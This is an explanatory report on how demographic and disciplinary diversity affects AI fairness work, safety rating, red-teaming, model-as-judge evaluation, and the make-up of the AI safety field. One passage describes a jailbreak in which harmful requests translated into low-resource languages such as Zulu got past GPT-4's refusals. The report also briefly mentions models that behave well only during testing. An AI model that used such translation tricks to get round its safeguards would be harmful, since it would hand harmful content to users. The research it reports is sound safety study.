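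Two male engineers were more likely to make similar prediction errors than a man and a woman were. A man's program and a woman's program were equally accurate but made errors about different people, so averaging their predictions improved accuracy, as the formula for correlated errors implies.

This is the best evidence so far that a mix of men and women can reduce errors in AI work, but averaging programs removes only the errors that differ between them. If skewed data leads every program to underrate women by 10 points, the average underrates them by 10 points too. The evidence is easy to misread, and VentureBeat first reported that white men were the worst at reducing AI bias. It later corrected its headline and article but still concluded that diverse teams will reduce compounding biases.

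The mixed "teams" also existed only in the calculation. The men and women never worked together, so the experiment leaves out both the useful arguments and the friction of a real team. A company that has two programs can measure directly how similar their errors are, instead of inferring it from the programmers' gender. It might gain as much by averaging two programs that use different methods, which engineers often do already.

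The experiment's biggest limitation is that Cowgill and colleagues chose the data. In most real projects, developers decide what data to collect, and the data is often biased because someone failed to notice who was missing. A diverse team might do better at that stage. Women in the experiment could notice that the data was skewed against women, but no participant could look for better data.

The four-page summary doesn't give the sizes of the effects, so it is unclear how much accuracy an employer would gain. Cowgill lists the full study among his working papers, and nobody seems to have repeated it. The study also dates from 2019, before companies built most of their products on large language models. One engineer writing a small prediction program is a poor model of hundreds of people training a system together. If two engineers now ask the same AI assistant to write their code, they may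 make similar mistakes regardless of their gender.

### Who studies fairness

People could also affect AI through the problems they choose to study. Tint (2026) found in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* that women were 34.7% of prominent researchers on fairness-related topics in language processing and 17.8% of those on other topics. Tint searched the field's main archive of papers for 15 keywords, took the 50 highest-ranked authors for each, and looked up their gender in profiles and biographies.

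| Keyword | Women among the top 50 authors |
|---|---|
| Bias | 40% |
| Ethics | 34% |
| Fairness | 30% |
| Question answering | 40% |
| Language models | 22% |
| Machine translation | 12% |
| Speech recognition | 8% |

The gap is 52 women out of 150 researchers, compared with 107 out of 600. Tint reports no significance test, but chance alone would very rarely produce a difference that large. The choice of keywords is a bigger concern, because only three of them concern fairness, and question answering, a technical topic, has as many women as bias does. Tint also found no author under more than one keyword, which is surprising for topics as close as bias and fairness and suggests that the search engine's ranking affected who was counted.

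The fairness group was less diverse geographically. Researchers at Asian institutions made up 10% of the fairness group and 26.5% of the others, while those at North American institutions made up a larger share of the fairness group than of the others.

Tao and Varshney (2021), in *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society*, found a smaller gender gap in a much larger sample. They took 71,605 machine-learning papers from an online archive and picked out the 1,077 that their authors had also labelled as about computers and society. They used software to estimate the gender and ethnicity of 103,094 authors from their names.

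| Authors' papers | Authors | Women | White | Asian | Hispanic | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about society | 99,460 | 21% | 50% | 37% | 8% | 6% |
| Some about society | 1,730 | 22% | 50% | 37% | 7% | 6% |
| All about society | 1,904 | 27% | 57% | 27% | 10% | 7% |

The software gives probabilities, so these percentages are rough. Its ethnicity estimates are based on American records, and it easily confuses Hispanic with southern European names. Tao and Varshney expected under-represented groups to do more of the research on society. Women did, as did Hispanic and Black authors by a small margin, but white authors' share rose as well. Tao and Varshney point out that this increase was larger among women than among men.

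Authors who wrote both kinds of paper (the middle row) were hardly more likely to be women than authors who never wrote about society. Nearly all of the difference came from people who wrote only about society. Some of them may be lawyers or social scientists who came to machine learning from professions with more women. If so, the gap partly reflects their earlier professions, and women within machine learning may choose topics much as men do.

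### Changing the agenda or dividing the work

If women are more likely to study fairness, hiring more women might lead the whole field to study it more. Alternatively, the amount of fairness research might depend on funding, and women might end up with more of the fairness research jobs. Neither study can show which is true, because both compare people at a single point in time.

A rough calculation shows how much having more women in the field could change the research agenda. If 6% of researchers work on ethics, in line with Silva's count of conference papers, and women's shares are those Tint found, then about 11% of women and 5% of men work on ethics. If women became half of the field and kept the same preferences, the share of researchers working on ethics would rise from 6% to about 8%. That would be a worthwhile increase, although most women would still work on other topics.

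Research agendas can also change a lot without much change in who does the research. The share of conference papers about safety grew about 13-fold between 2020 and 2025, while the share of women in AI barely changed in most countries.

Tint suggests several reasons for the division of labour. Women may find fairness groups more welcoming, students may follow role models of their own gender, and professors may favour students like themselves. Researchers whose languages have few datasets may be unable to do much ordinary language processing. These explanations are plausible, but Tint doesn't test them. The difference between them matters, since a woman may study fairness by choice or leave speech recognition because nobody will work with her.

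Women are also unevenly spread across technical fields that have little to do with fairness. In *Voices of Her*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2023) examined 78,000 AI scholars and inferred the gender of about half from their names. Among those scholars, women made up 18% overall, 27% in language processing and 13% in robotics. Women's co-authors were about 1.5 times as likely to be women as the average scholar's co-authors, so research teams are probably less mixed than their fields.

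This sorting affects what a team notices. A speech-recognition group in which four of the 50 leading researchers are women gains little from women nearby who study bias, unless it reads their work and acts on it. Tao and Varshney doubt that it will, because they expect mainstream researchers to discount work that draws on personal experience. They predict that machine learning will either push out research on society or broaden what it counts as knowledge. Neither had clearly happened by 2025, when ethics still made up about the same share of conference papers as in 2020. A company can have the same problem if its ethics staff are diverse but the people who train its models are not.

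### Gender Shades

The best-known example of a researcher's background leading to a discovery about AI is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. Buolamwini, a Black student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had found that face-detection software missed her face until she put on a white mask. She and Gebru, who is also Black, then tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph.

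They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, so that the test would include enough women and men with both darker and lighter skin. Existing collections of test photographs consisted mostly of people with lighter skin. The systems made these shares of errors:

| System | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
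|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

An overall score would not have shown most of this. Microsoft's system was right for about 94% of all the photographs but wrong for one in five of the darker-skinned women.

All three companies named in the original study released new versions of their programs within about seven months. Microsoft said it had added more varied photographs to its training data and improved its program. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018, error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. The rates were higher at two companies the original study had not named, 31.4% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos. Nobody had measured those two earlier, so they may also have improved, but the contrast suggests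 that publicly naming a company speeds up repairs.

The companies later went further, with IBM ending sales of general-purpose facial recognition in 2020 and Microsoft announcing in 2022 that it would withdraw the feature that guesses gender. By then facial recognition faced much wider criticism, especially over police use, so *Gender Shades* was at most one cause among several.

Buolamwini's experience clearly gave her a reason to look for the fault, but she and Gebru had other advantages over an ordinary product team. Both knew the technology well, and Gebru had just completed a doctorate in computer vision. A dermatologist also checked their classification of skin types, and Buolamwini could publish embarrassing results without risking a job at any of the companies. Their finding therefore does not necessarily mean that an AI company with more Black women on its staff would have found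 the fault itself.

Brendan Klare and colleagues, one of whom worked for the FBI, had already reported similar faults in 2012. They found that six face-recognition programs were less accurate for women, Black people and young adults. They studied a different task, matching faces to identities, and their paper did not cause a public outcry. *Gender Shades* was new partly because it combined gender with skin colour and partly because it tested products that anyone could buy.

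Independence is hard to judge even within this case. Gebru worked at Microsoft's research division when the study came out, and the study still reported Microsoft's errors. In December 2020 she lost her job at Google, where she helped lead the ethical AI team, in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The two companies responded very differently to someone with the same background and expertise. Hiring someone because she may notice faults is therefore not enough unless the company is also willing to hear about them.

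Separating these influences would take many audits by people with different backgrounds, skills and employers, including audits that found nothing. *Gender Shades* is famous because it found a problem, and nobody knows how many similar suspicions produced no findings.

### What developers say about their own teams

Many developers believe that diverse teams are better at finding bias. De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026), in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, questioned 25 people at one large software company with offices in Brazil and Portugal. The participants worked on four projects: a sign-language translator, predictive models for an oil company, language models for education, and a facial-recognition system for a cosmetics firm. Of the 25, 16 were men and 20 were White.

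The participants said that diversity helps a team spot bias, empathize with users, make fairer decisions and question its assumptions. Most of these statements are general. For example, one participant thought an all-white team might have nobody sensitive enough to notice racial bias, but didn't describe a case where this had happened.

A few accounts are more specific. On the sign-language project, a deaf colleague made the team reconsider how people would use the product, and one participant said this "completely changed the way we worked". Another team added people with vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches of skin, to its training photographs. These examples fit the theory that people notice what they know about. The deaf colleague knew how deaf people communicate, which the project needed, but this doesn't show that a deaf engineer would have improved the oil company's models.

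Even the specific accounts don't show that the finished systems were less biased, because nobody measured the systems. The participants also couldn't compare their project with the same project done by a less diverse team. People are also poor judges of how diversity affects their work. In the murder-mystery experiment with fraternities and sororities, groups with an outsider solved the case more often but thought they had worked together less well.

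The interviewers, who were studying fairness, knew who the participants were. No participant reported tension or any other drawback of diversity, although other studies of software teams have found some. De Souza Santos and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have given the answers they thought acceptable. They also report less than five hours of recordings from 22 interviews that supposedly lasted at least 23 minutes each, which would total more than eight hours. This discrepancy raises doubts about how carefully the study was written up.

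A later paper, *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (De Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola, 2026), apparently draws on the same 25 people, so it probably isn't independent confirmation. It describes the same four projects, interview dates and mix of participants. It lists six warning signs of bias: oversimplified settings, unbalanced data, unsuitable performance measures, unplanned testing, a lack of awareness of users' diversity, and a team whose members are too alike.

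This paper also draws on observation of two groups (77 and 30 members) on the company's messaging system, and on testing documents from one project. These sources strengthen the case for some of the technical signs, but for the sign about teams, the paper quotes only participants' opinions.

The technical signs are more useful because anybody can check them. One participant described a model with 90% accuracy that got an entire class of cases wrong, which can easily happen when that class makes up a tenth of the data. An engineer of any background will find the fault by breaking down the results by class. The same participant described training a system only on people in front of plain backgrounds to keep the task simple. Asking where people will use the product would expose this problem. A diverse team may be more likely to ask such questions, but a company can also put them on a checklist.

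The interviews can still help researchers choose which decisions to observe in a better study, such as who proposes adding a group to the data and whether the others agree. A researcher could then follow many projects and compare the systems' error rates for each group of users between teams that include a member of that group and teams that don't.

### Loss of control and other severe risks

No study seems to have linked AI developers' demographic background to how much attention they give in their work to loss of control, biological weapons or other severe risks. The closest evidence is the London survey's finding that women were more likely than men to name bias as their greatest worry. That finding is about people's worries rather than their work, and bias is a different kind of harm from these severe risks.

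Studies of bias are a poor substitute for studies of safety, because nobody has experienced a loss of control over AI as Buolamwini experienced a face-detection failure. Cowgill and colleagues' finding about correlated errors could apply more widely, since men and women might also make different mistakes when they judge whether a model is safe. But the researchers could detect this pattern only because they knew every person's true score, and nobody yet knows how future AI systems will behave.

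Researchers could still test part of the question. They could hide several dangerous behaviours in a model, ask a few hundred engineers to look for them separately, and record which ones each person finds. Comparing pairs of engineers would show whether people of different genders, nationalities or professions find different behaviours, and which of these differences matters most. To learn whether mixed teams use what their members know, the researchers would then need to have some of the engineers search in teams.

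## Who judges and tests AI systems for harm

Companies pay raters to judge thousands of a system's outputs, and use those judgments to train the system and to measure how safe it is. A rater's judgment that an answer is harmful affects the system only if it is kept through several steps.

### How judgments enter a system

To train a chatbot, a company typically shows raters two answers to the same question and asks which is better. It uses their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. It then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. To test the chatbot, the company asks raters to mark outputs as safe or unsafe. It combines several raters' marks into one label per output, often by majority vote, and reports how many outputs are labeled unsafe.

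A minority's judgment can disappear at each stage. The company may never recruit the people who hold it, or its quality checks may remove them, because a rater who often disagrees with the others looks careless. A majority vote then discards the minority's judgment, and training can discard it even without a vote. If 70% of raters prefer one answer and 30% prefer another, a reward model can learn that split accurately, but a chatbot trained to get the highest score will give the more popular answer nearly every time.

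### One conversation and 104 raters

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot replies cheerfully that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 Americans who rated this conversation, 61 called it unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Among White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of Black raters.

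Although 104 people rated this conversation, most rating work uses only three to five people per item, according to *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). The next table shows how often a majority of five raters would call the conversation unsafe if White and Black raters in general answered as these did.

| Panel of five | Chance that a majority says "unsafe" |
|---|---|
| 5 White | 25% |
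| 4 White, 1 Black | 36% |
| 3 White, 2 Black | 49% |
| 2 White, 3 Black | 63% |
| 1 White, 4 Black | 75% |
| 5 Black | 84% |

A panel's verdict also depends on chance. Five people drawn at random from all 104 would produce an "unsafe" majority about two times in three, so a second panel could easily reverse the first one's verdict. A larger panel reduces the role of chance, but the verdict still depends on who is on the panel. With hundreds of White and Black raters, the majority would say "unsafe" only if more than about 41% of the panel were Black.

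Matching the panel to the population doesn't establish which label is right. Black people made up 22% of the 104 raters but are about 13% of Americans. Reweighting the raters to match the US population lowers the "unsafe" share from 59% to about 49%, just short of a majority.

The percentages represent 9 of 25 White raters and 16 of 23 Black raters. With groups this small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 60 percentage points. Homan and colleagues also chose this conversation to illustrate disagreement, and among hundreds of conversations, some will show large gaps by chance.

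### The DICES studies

The conversation comes from DICES, a collection of ratings of conversations in which people deliberately provoked a chatbot into giving bad answers. Researchers at Google and two British universities released it in 2023. In one part, 173 people in India and the United States rated 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 people rating each. In the other, 123 Americans of varied ages and ethnicities all rated the same 350 conversations. They answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" meant the conversation counted as unsafe.

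Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 American raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They removed 6 of the 29 Black raters and 5 of the 30 White raters, so this filter doesn't seem to have excluded one of these two groups much more than the other.

A safety expert at the company also labelled the 350 conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the majority of the diverse raters said "safe" in 30% of them, while the reverse happened in only 4%. A varied group of raters therefore doesn't necessarily make a test stricter. Majority voting may be part of the reason, because it can pass a conversation that nearly half the raters object to. A company could send a conversation to an expert whenever, say, a third of raters object, though it would have to check many more false alarms.

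Homan and colleagues analysed the ratings from both parts together. Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations of the two did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to doubt that a conversation was safe, while East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call it unsafe. Age also mattered, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction. According to the text, older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, but according to a chart caption, they gave fewer "unsafe" ratings.

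### Images

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) ran a larger study, using images instead of conversations, for *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*. They recruited 630 people in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. The raters scored about 1,000 AI-generated images from 0 (harmless) to 4.

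Women gave an average score of 1.08 and men 0.85. Black raters averaged 1.20 and White raters 0.77. These differences are clear but modest. If one woman and one man score an image, the woman gives the higher score roughly 55% of the time. A Black rater gives a higher score than a White rater roughly 57% of the time. For the youngest and oldest raters, the figure is 50.3%, which is almost even.

Differences between groups narrowed when raters judged how harmful other people would find the image. The 55% fell to 52%, and the 57% to 53%. Raters evidently have some idea of what offends people unlike themselves, so a company could recover part of a missing group's judgment by asking its raters what would offend other people.

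Five raters trained in a written safety policy had already judged each image. They were often more lenient than the diverse raters. For about a quarter of the images, most of the trained raters said "safe" while the diverse raters' overall verdict was "unsafe". The disagreement was greatest over bias. Expert raters were stricter than the crowd in DICES and more lenient here, so what raters have learned to look for probably matters more than whether they are experts. Nobody recorded the trained raters' backgrounds, which could also have affected their judgments.

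*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly identical figures from 637 raters, apparently using the same ratings with slightly different exclusions. It adds a simulation of ordinary tests, which repeatedly drew a panel of five raters from one group and a comparison panel of five from everyone else, and noted which images the two usually labelled differently. Among 450 images involving bias, panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 that the comparison panel passed. White panels passed 17 that the comparison panel flagged.

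A company that used only White raters would thus miss bias in only about 4% of the images in this set. The share would probably be lower for ordinary images, because the team chose pictures that had divided the trained raters.

### Differences between individuals

People in the same group also disagree a great deal. Agreement among the image raters was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Black raters in the youngest age band agreed with one another almost 1.4 times as closely as with everyone else, the largest ratio for any group, but they still disagreed a lot among themselves. Agreement among the DICES raters was also 0.24, and *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found that their demographics predicted their ratings only weakly.

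Treating several ratings from the same person as independent is a common statistical mistake that makes demographic effects look more certain than they are. In one dataset, 262 people rated the offensiveness of 1,500 online comments, giving about 13,000 ratings in total, or roughly 50 each. Some people are easily offended and give high scores to everything. If a few of them happen to be in the same age group, an analysis that makes this mistake will count their temperament hundreds of times as evidence about age.

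In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) corrected this by giving each rater a personal baseline. None of the previously significant effects of gender, ethnicity, age and education in that dataset remained statistically significant, though the estimates hardly changed. For example, the extra 0.18 points that Black raters seemed to give became 0.19, but the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, grew from 0.04 to 0.16. This means 262 people are too few to establish an effect of this size, not that background has no effect.

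A rater's background may matter more for particular comments than on average. Maurer and colleagues found that older raters reacted more strongly to hateful words. In another dataset, women may have reacted more strongly to slurs about prostitution. The researchers suggest asking many women of different backgrounds to rate comments with slurs aimed at women, and using fewer raters for comments that nobody disputes. But when they split the thousands of raters in one dataset into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

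Research on other posts also suggests that demographics explain little overall. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in sexism labels, leaving at most 8% for demographics and everything else about the raters. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found generally small associations between raters' traits and their ratings of harmful election posts, the largest with political ideology. A panel balanced by gender and ethnicity could still lack political diversity.

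*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that identity affects judgments more consistently on socially charged subjects than on tasks such as comparing the meanings of words. It seems reasonable to recruit people from different demographic groups when testing for bias or hate speech, but to expect most of the disagreement to be within each group.

### Who finds faults by attacking a system

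Raters can judge only the outputs they are shown. Red-teamers try to provoke bad outputs, so their backgrounds could affect which faults a company learns about.

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) told red-teamers which rule to try to make a model break and which demographic group to target, so that the attacks covered many combinations of the two. They then asked people inside and outside the targeted group to judge the results. Members of the group were more likely to conclude that the model had broken the rule. This is further evidence that raters' backgrounds affect their judgments, but it doesn't show that members of a group are better at finding a model's faults.

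A Singapore government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, came closer to testing that in late 2024. It brought together teams from nine Asian countries, including specialists in language and culture, to look for cultural bias in four language models. The teams found bias in English and in their own languages. But each team concentrated on stereotypes from its own country, so the teams would have found different faults even if they had all been equally good at spotting every kind. A fair comparison would also have required, for example, the Japanese team to look for Indian stereotypes.

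Testers can sometimes find a fault in a language they don't speak. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to put harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several languages, they got harmful answers from GPT-4 to 79% of the requests, most of which the model refused in English. They had to think of trying these languages, but they didn't need a colleague who spoke them. A stereotype that exists only in Zulu would be harder to find this way, because a tester would have to know about it before writing a request to translate.

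A few of the people who sign up for a testing exercise can also end up doing most of the testing. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected almost 39,000 attacks on Anthropic's models from about 300 people, and around 50 of those people produced some 80% of the attacks. A company that wants varied attacks should therefore count how many attacks come from people of each background, not just how many people of each background it recruits.

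### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Whether a joke is offensive depends partly on who hears it. But a vote among varied raters can't settle whether instructions for growing a virus would work, because the answer doesn't depend on who reads them. Testers of such instructions need enough specialist knowledge to recognise a correct answer and to notice when a plausible one leaves out an essential step.

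Judging whether an AI system is harmful can require very specialised knowledge. For the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025), virologists wrote questions about practical laboratory problems. Other virologists, who had internet access and answered only questions in their own specialities, averaged 22%. OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. If specialists miss most questions in their own fields, a general safety team has little chance of judging a model's virology advice unaided. This is one reason for companies to bring in outside evaluators with specialist knowledge.

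For these tests, two virologists who study different viruses probably add more to each other's knowledge than two who differ only in gender or nationality. A laboratory technician might also notice a practical difficulty that a professor has forgotten. No published experiment appears to have tested whether teams with a mix of specialities find more dangerous capabilities, so the case for mixing them is an inference from the nature of the work.

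### Models as substitute raters

Hiring a varied group of human raters costs money. Raters in the 2025 image study were each paid $22.50 to judge about 50 images, or 45 cents a judgment. At about 32 judgments per image, each image cost roughly $14 to rate, while a panel of five would cost $2.25. A language model can do the same work for much less and isn't harmed by looking at violent pictures, so companies have good reason to use models instead of people.

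*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tests how well 45 language models predict how groups of people answer questions. It combines 20 existing datasets, on subjects from moral dilemmas to political opinions. A model scores 100 if it predicts the distribution of answers perfectly, and 0 if it does no better than assuming every answer is equally popular.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. For example, if 70% of people call an output unsafe and 30% call it safe, a model with a score of 40 might predict a split of 58 to 42. That prediction gets the majority right but is much closer to an even split than people's actual judgments are.

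Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where people mostly agreed, but worsened them on the questions that divided people most, where a company most needs varied raters. Hu and colleagues attribute part of the decline to training that rewards a single best answer, which can also remove a minority's preferences from a chatbot.

The models' predictions were also worse when they imitated a particular group instead of the general population. The top five models' scores fell by between 1 and 5 points on average. Describing people by how religious they were lowered scores by about 10 points, while describing them by gender lowered scores by only about 1. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed a lot, so the drop would probably be smaller on typical questions.

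All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Larger models did better, and scores correlated strongly with performance on a difficult test of general knowledge, so the best models of late 2026 may well predict people's answers more accurately. Better general knowledge might not fix the problem with divisive questions, which came from later training.

Rastogi and colleagues tried the idea on their images with a small Google model. Without any description of a rater, the model's scores had almost no correlation with people's (a rank correlation of 0.02). Telling the model which age, gender and ethnicity to represent raised the correlation to 0.23, which is still weak. The improvement was about the same for every group, so the descriptions may have made the model's scores more like people's in general, without capturing much about how the groups differ.

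### When models share mistakes

A company could combine the judgments of several models from different developers by vote, hoping that their mistakes cancel out. As with human judges, this works only if their errors are not too strongly correlated.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 questions, each with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the three wrong answers at random. In a second comparison, of 349 models on questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

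Some of this overlap is not unique to AI, because people who get a question wrong would often choose the same tempting answers. Kim and colleagues did not give people the same questions, but they cite a separate study of creative tasks in which models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did.

Shared mistakes distort tests in which one model judges another. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. The judge gets 80 right, and its 20 mistakes all fall among the 30 questions the first model got wrong. If both give the same wrong answer on 12 of those 20 questions, the judge will mark those 12 answers correct and give the model a score of 82 instead of 70. Kim and colleagues found that judges in practice overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

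Adding more judges may not help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 models guessing at random would do as well if each question had four options.

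A team's makeup therefore includes the models its engineers use to write code or look for faults. If a company tests a new model with one of its older ones, the two may share blind spots, since the company probably trained them on similar data using similar methods.

Checking for shared mistakes is easier with models than with people. A company can give hundreds of models the same questions and choose as judges accurate models that make different mistakes. This requires questions with known answers, and the models' errors on those may be a poor guide to their errors on a new danger, such as a system that behaves well only during testing.

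## Who works on AI safety and which dangers they study

The people most worried about severe risks from AI may be a less diverse group than AI researchers in general. If they have similar backgrounds and learned about the subject from the same few writers, they could share blind spots however much attention they give to safety.

### The people

Nobody has counted everyone in AI safety, but AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) gives a rough picture. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. For comparison, it surveyed about 250 people who did no technical alignment work but were active in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money.

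| | Alignment researchers | Effective altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Men for each woman | Almost 9 | About 2 |
| Age of the majority | Under 30 | Over 30 |
| Politically progressive | About 55% | About 80% |
| Conservative | 4 people | 2 people |
| Two or more years in the field | About 40% | About 65% |

Women made up about 10% of the alignment researchers, roughly half their share in the London survey of AI researchers. A random sample the size of AE Studio's, 125 people, from a field with 18% women would include about 22 women on average, and as few as 12 or 13 in only one or two of every hundred samples. AI safety therefore seems to be even more male than the field it recruits from.

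However, AE Studio found nearly all its respondents by posting on two forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum. The survey probably missed people who work on alignment at a company and never visit either site. It also dates from early 2024, and the number of safety papers at leading conferences more than doubled the following year.

Most of the alignment researchers were new to the field, and many apparently came through training programmes. About three-quarters of the sample, 93 people, were living on research grants. AE Studio gave $40 to charity for each of them, and 63 chose to send the donation to AI Safety Camp or SERI MATS, two programmes that train newcomers.

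The respondents generally didn't think the field was on course to solve alignment before AGI arrived, and more than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. They were most enthusiastic about testing models and studying how they work inside, and least enthusiastic about theory. Most did not expect AGI within five years but mistakenly thought their colleagues did. People who overestimate how much others agree may keep their doubts to themselves, which can make a field look more uniform than it is.

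### Recruitment and money

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues argue that many people in the field form an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They trace its ideas to effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority. Four activities sustain the community: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research, and prize competitions. A student might read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with a university club, follow the forums, and join an AI company while still getting most of her ideas about safety from this community.

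Ahmed credited the AI safety field's shared beliefs with making it unusually good at recruiting people and spreading information, according to *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's report on a Stanford workshop. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own institutions outside universities escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths. One such strength is criticism from reviewers who don't share the writer's assumptions.

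For years the field relied heavily on a few donors, especially the foundation Open Philanthropy. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried started a large fund, but it closed when his company FTX went bankrupt that year. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a forum author's own count of grants and papers, finds that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and others set up programmes. Investors have also put about $268 million into safety start-ups.

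The same count gives some reason to doubt that donors dictate what researchers study. Interpretability, the study of how models work inside, received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. But grant totals exclude the salaries that companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay interpretability researchers, so companies may have set that priority instead.

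The people entering the field may also be changing. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes an effective-altruism retreat, mostly about AI safety and policy, where people responded to a discussion of charity with surprise that any charities might work. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that some newcomers now join because of AI without adopting the movement's older beliefs.

### The leaders' estimates

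In February 2026, the organisers of a small summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety asked these leaders to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and none was below 5%.

At least three-quarters of these leaders therefore gave a figure above 10%, the median in AI Impacts' latest survey of researchers. But the summit asked about catastrophe from any cause, including nuclear war, while AI Impacts asked only about AI. The summit's respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One put the chance of extinction alone below 10% and thought that a future in which people had lost power might not be bad.

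The organisers caution that the sample probably leans towards people who already think these risks deserve attention. Someone who puts the danger at 1% is unlikely to make a career of studying it, let alone be invited to such a summit. The 25% figure therefore helps show what the field's leaders believe, but it adds little evidence that the danger is real.

Of the 59 leaders, 43 wanted the field to put more resources into work on the danger that people use AI to seize power. As a group, the leaders leaned slightly towards doing less about AI systems taking over by themselves, mostly because of respondents who expected AGI later than 2032. When asked to choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% picked technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14, well behind advocacy and policy.

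One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they held similar ideas, had them read essays by leading figures recommending this priority, and then reported their agreement. He guessed that the attendees represented about 30% of the thinking on AI safety and existential risk. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which essays were most prominent, and that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading them. Surveying the same people before any essays circulated would have shown who was right.

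### Whether the make-up narrows the agenda

Ahmed and colleagues have good evidence that an AI safety community exists, because its forums, prizes and career programmes are public. It is harder to show that this community studies the wrong things, or that different people would study better ones.

AE Studio did find some differences between men and women. Female alignment researchers were slightly less likely to see alignment as controlling AI rather than coexisting with it. They were more likely to want researchers from other disciplines, and slightly less likely to think alignment researchers need a background in computing, mathematics, physics or engineering. Having more women in the field might therefore broaden its research agenda. But these results come from about a dozen women in a study that made many comparisons without choosing beforehand which to test, so they justify little beyond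 running a better survey.

Some of the criticism comes from inside the field, including from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both studied existential risk. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that the field depends on a "techno-utopian approach", which values a vast, technologically advanced future so highly that it counts losing that future among the worst outcomes possible. Most people don't share this view, so Cremer and Kemp wanted a wider public to help decide which risks to take. Their evidence about values comes mainly from influential texts, which may not reflect what most researchers think.

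Their evidence about money is more direct. When they published the paper, they reported that senior scholars had privately worried that criticising leading figures could cost them funding. This is first-hand testimony that some people in a field with few donors felt pressure to keep quiet. It doesn't show how many did, or what they would otherwise have studied.

In AE Studio's survey, only about a quarter of the effective altruists agreed that their movement should focus mainly on the long-term future. This is weak evidence against the claim about values, because the sample left out the movement's alignment researchers. A comment on the results also cites much larger surveys in which the most committed effective altruists favour long-term causes.

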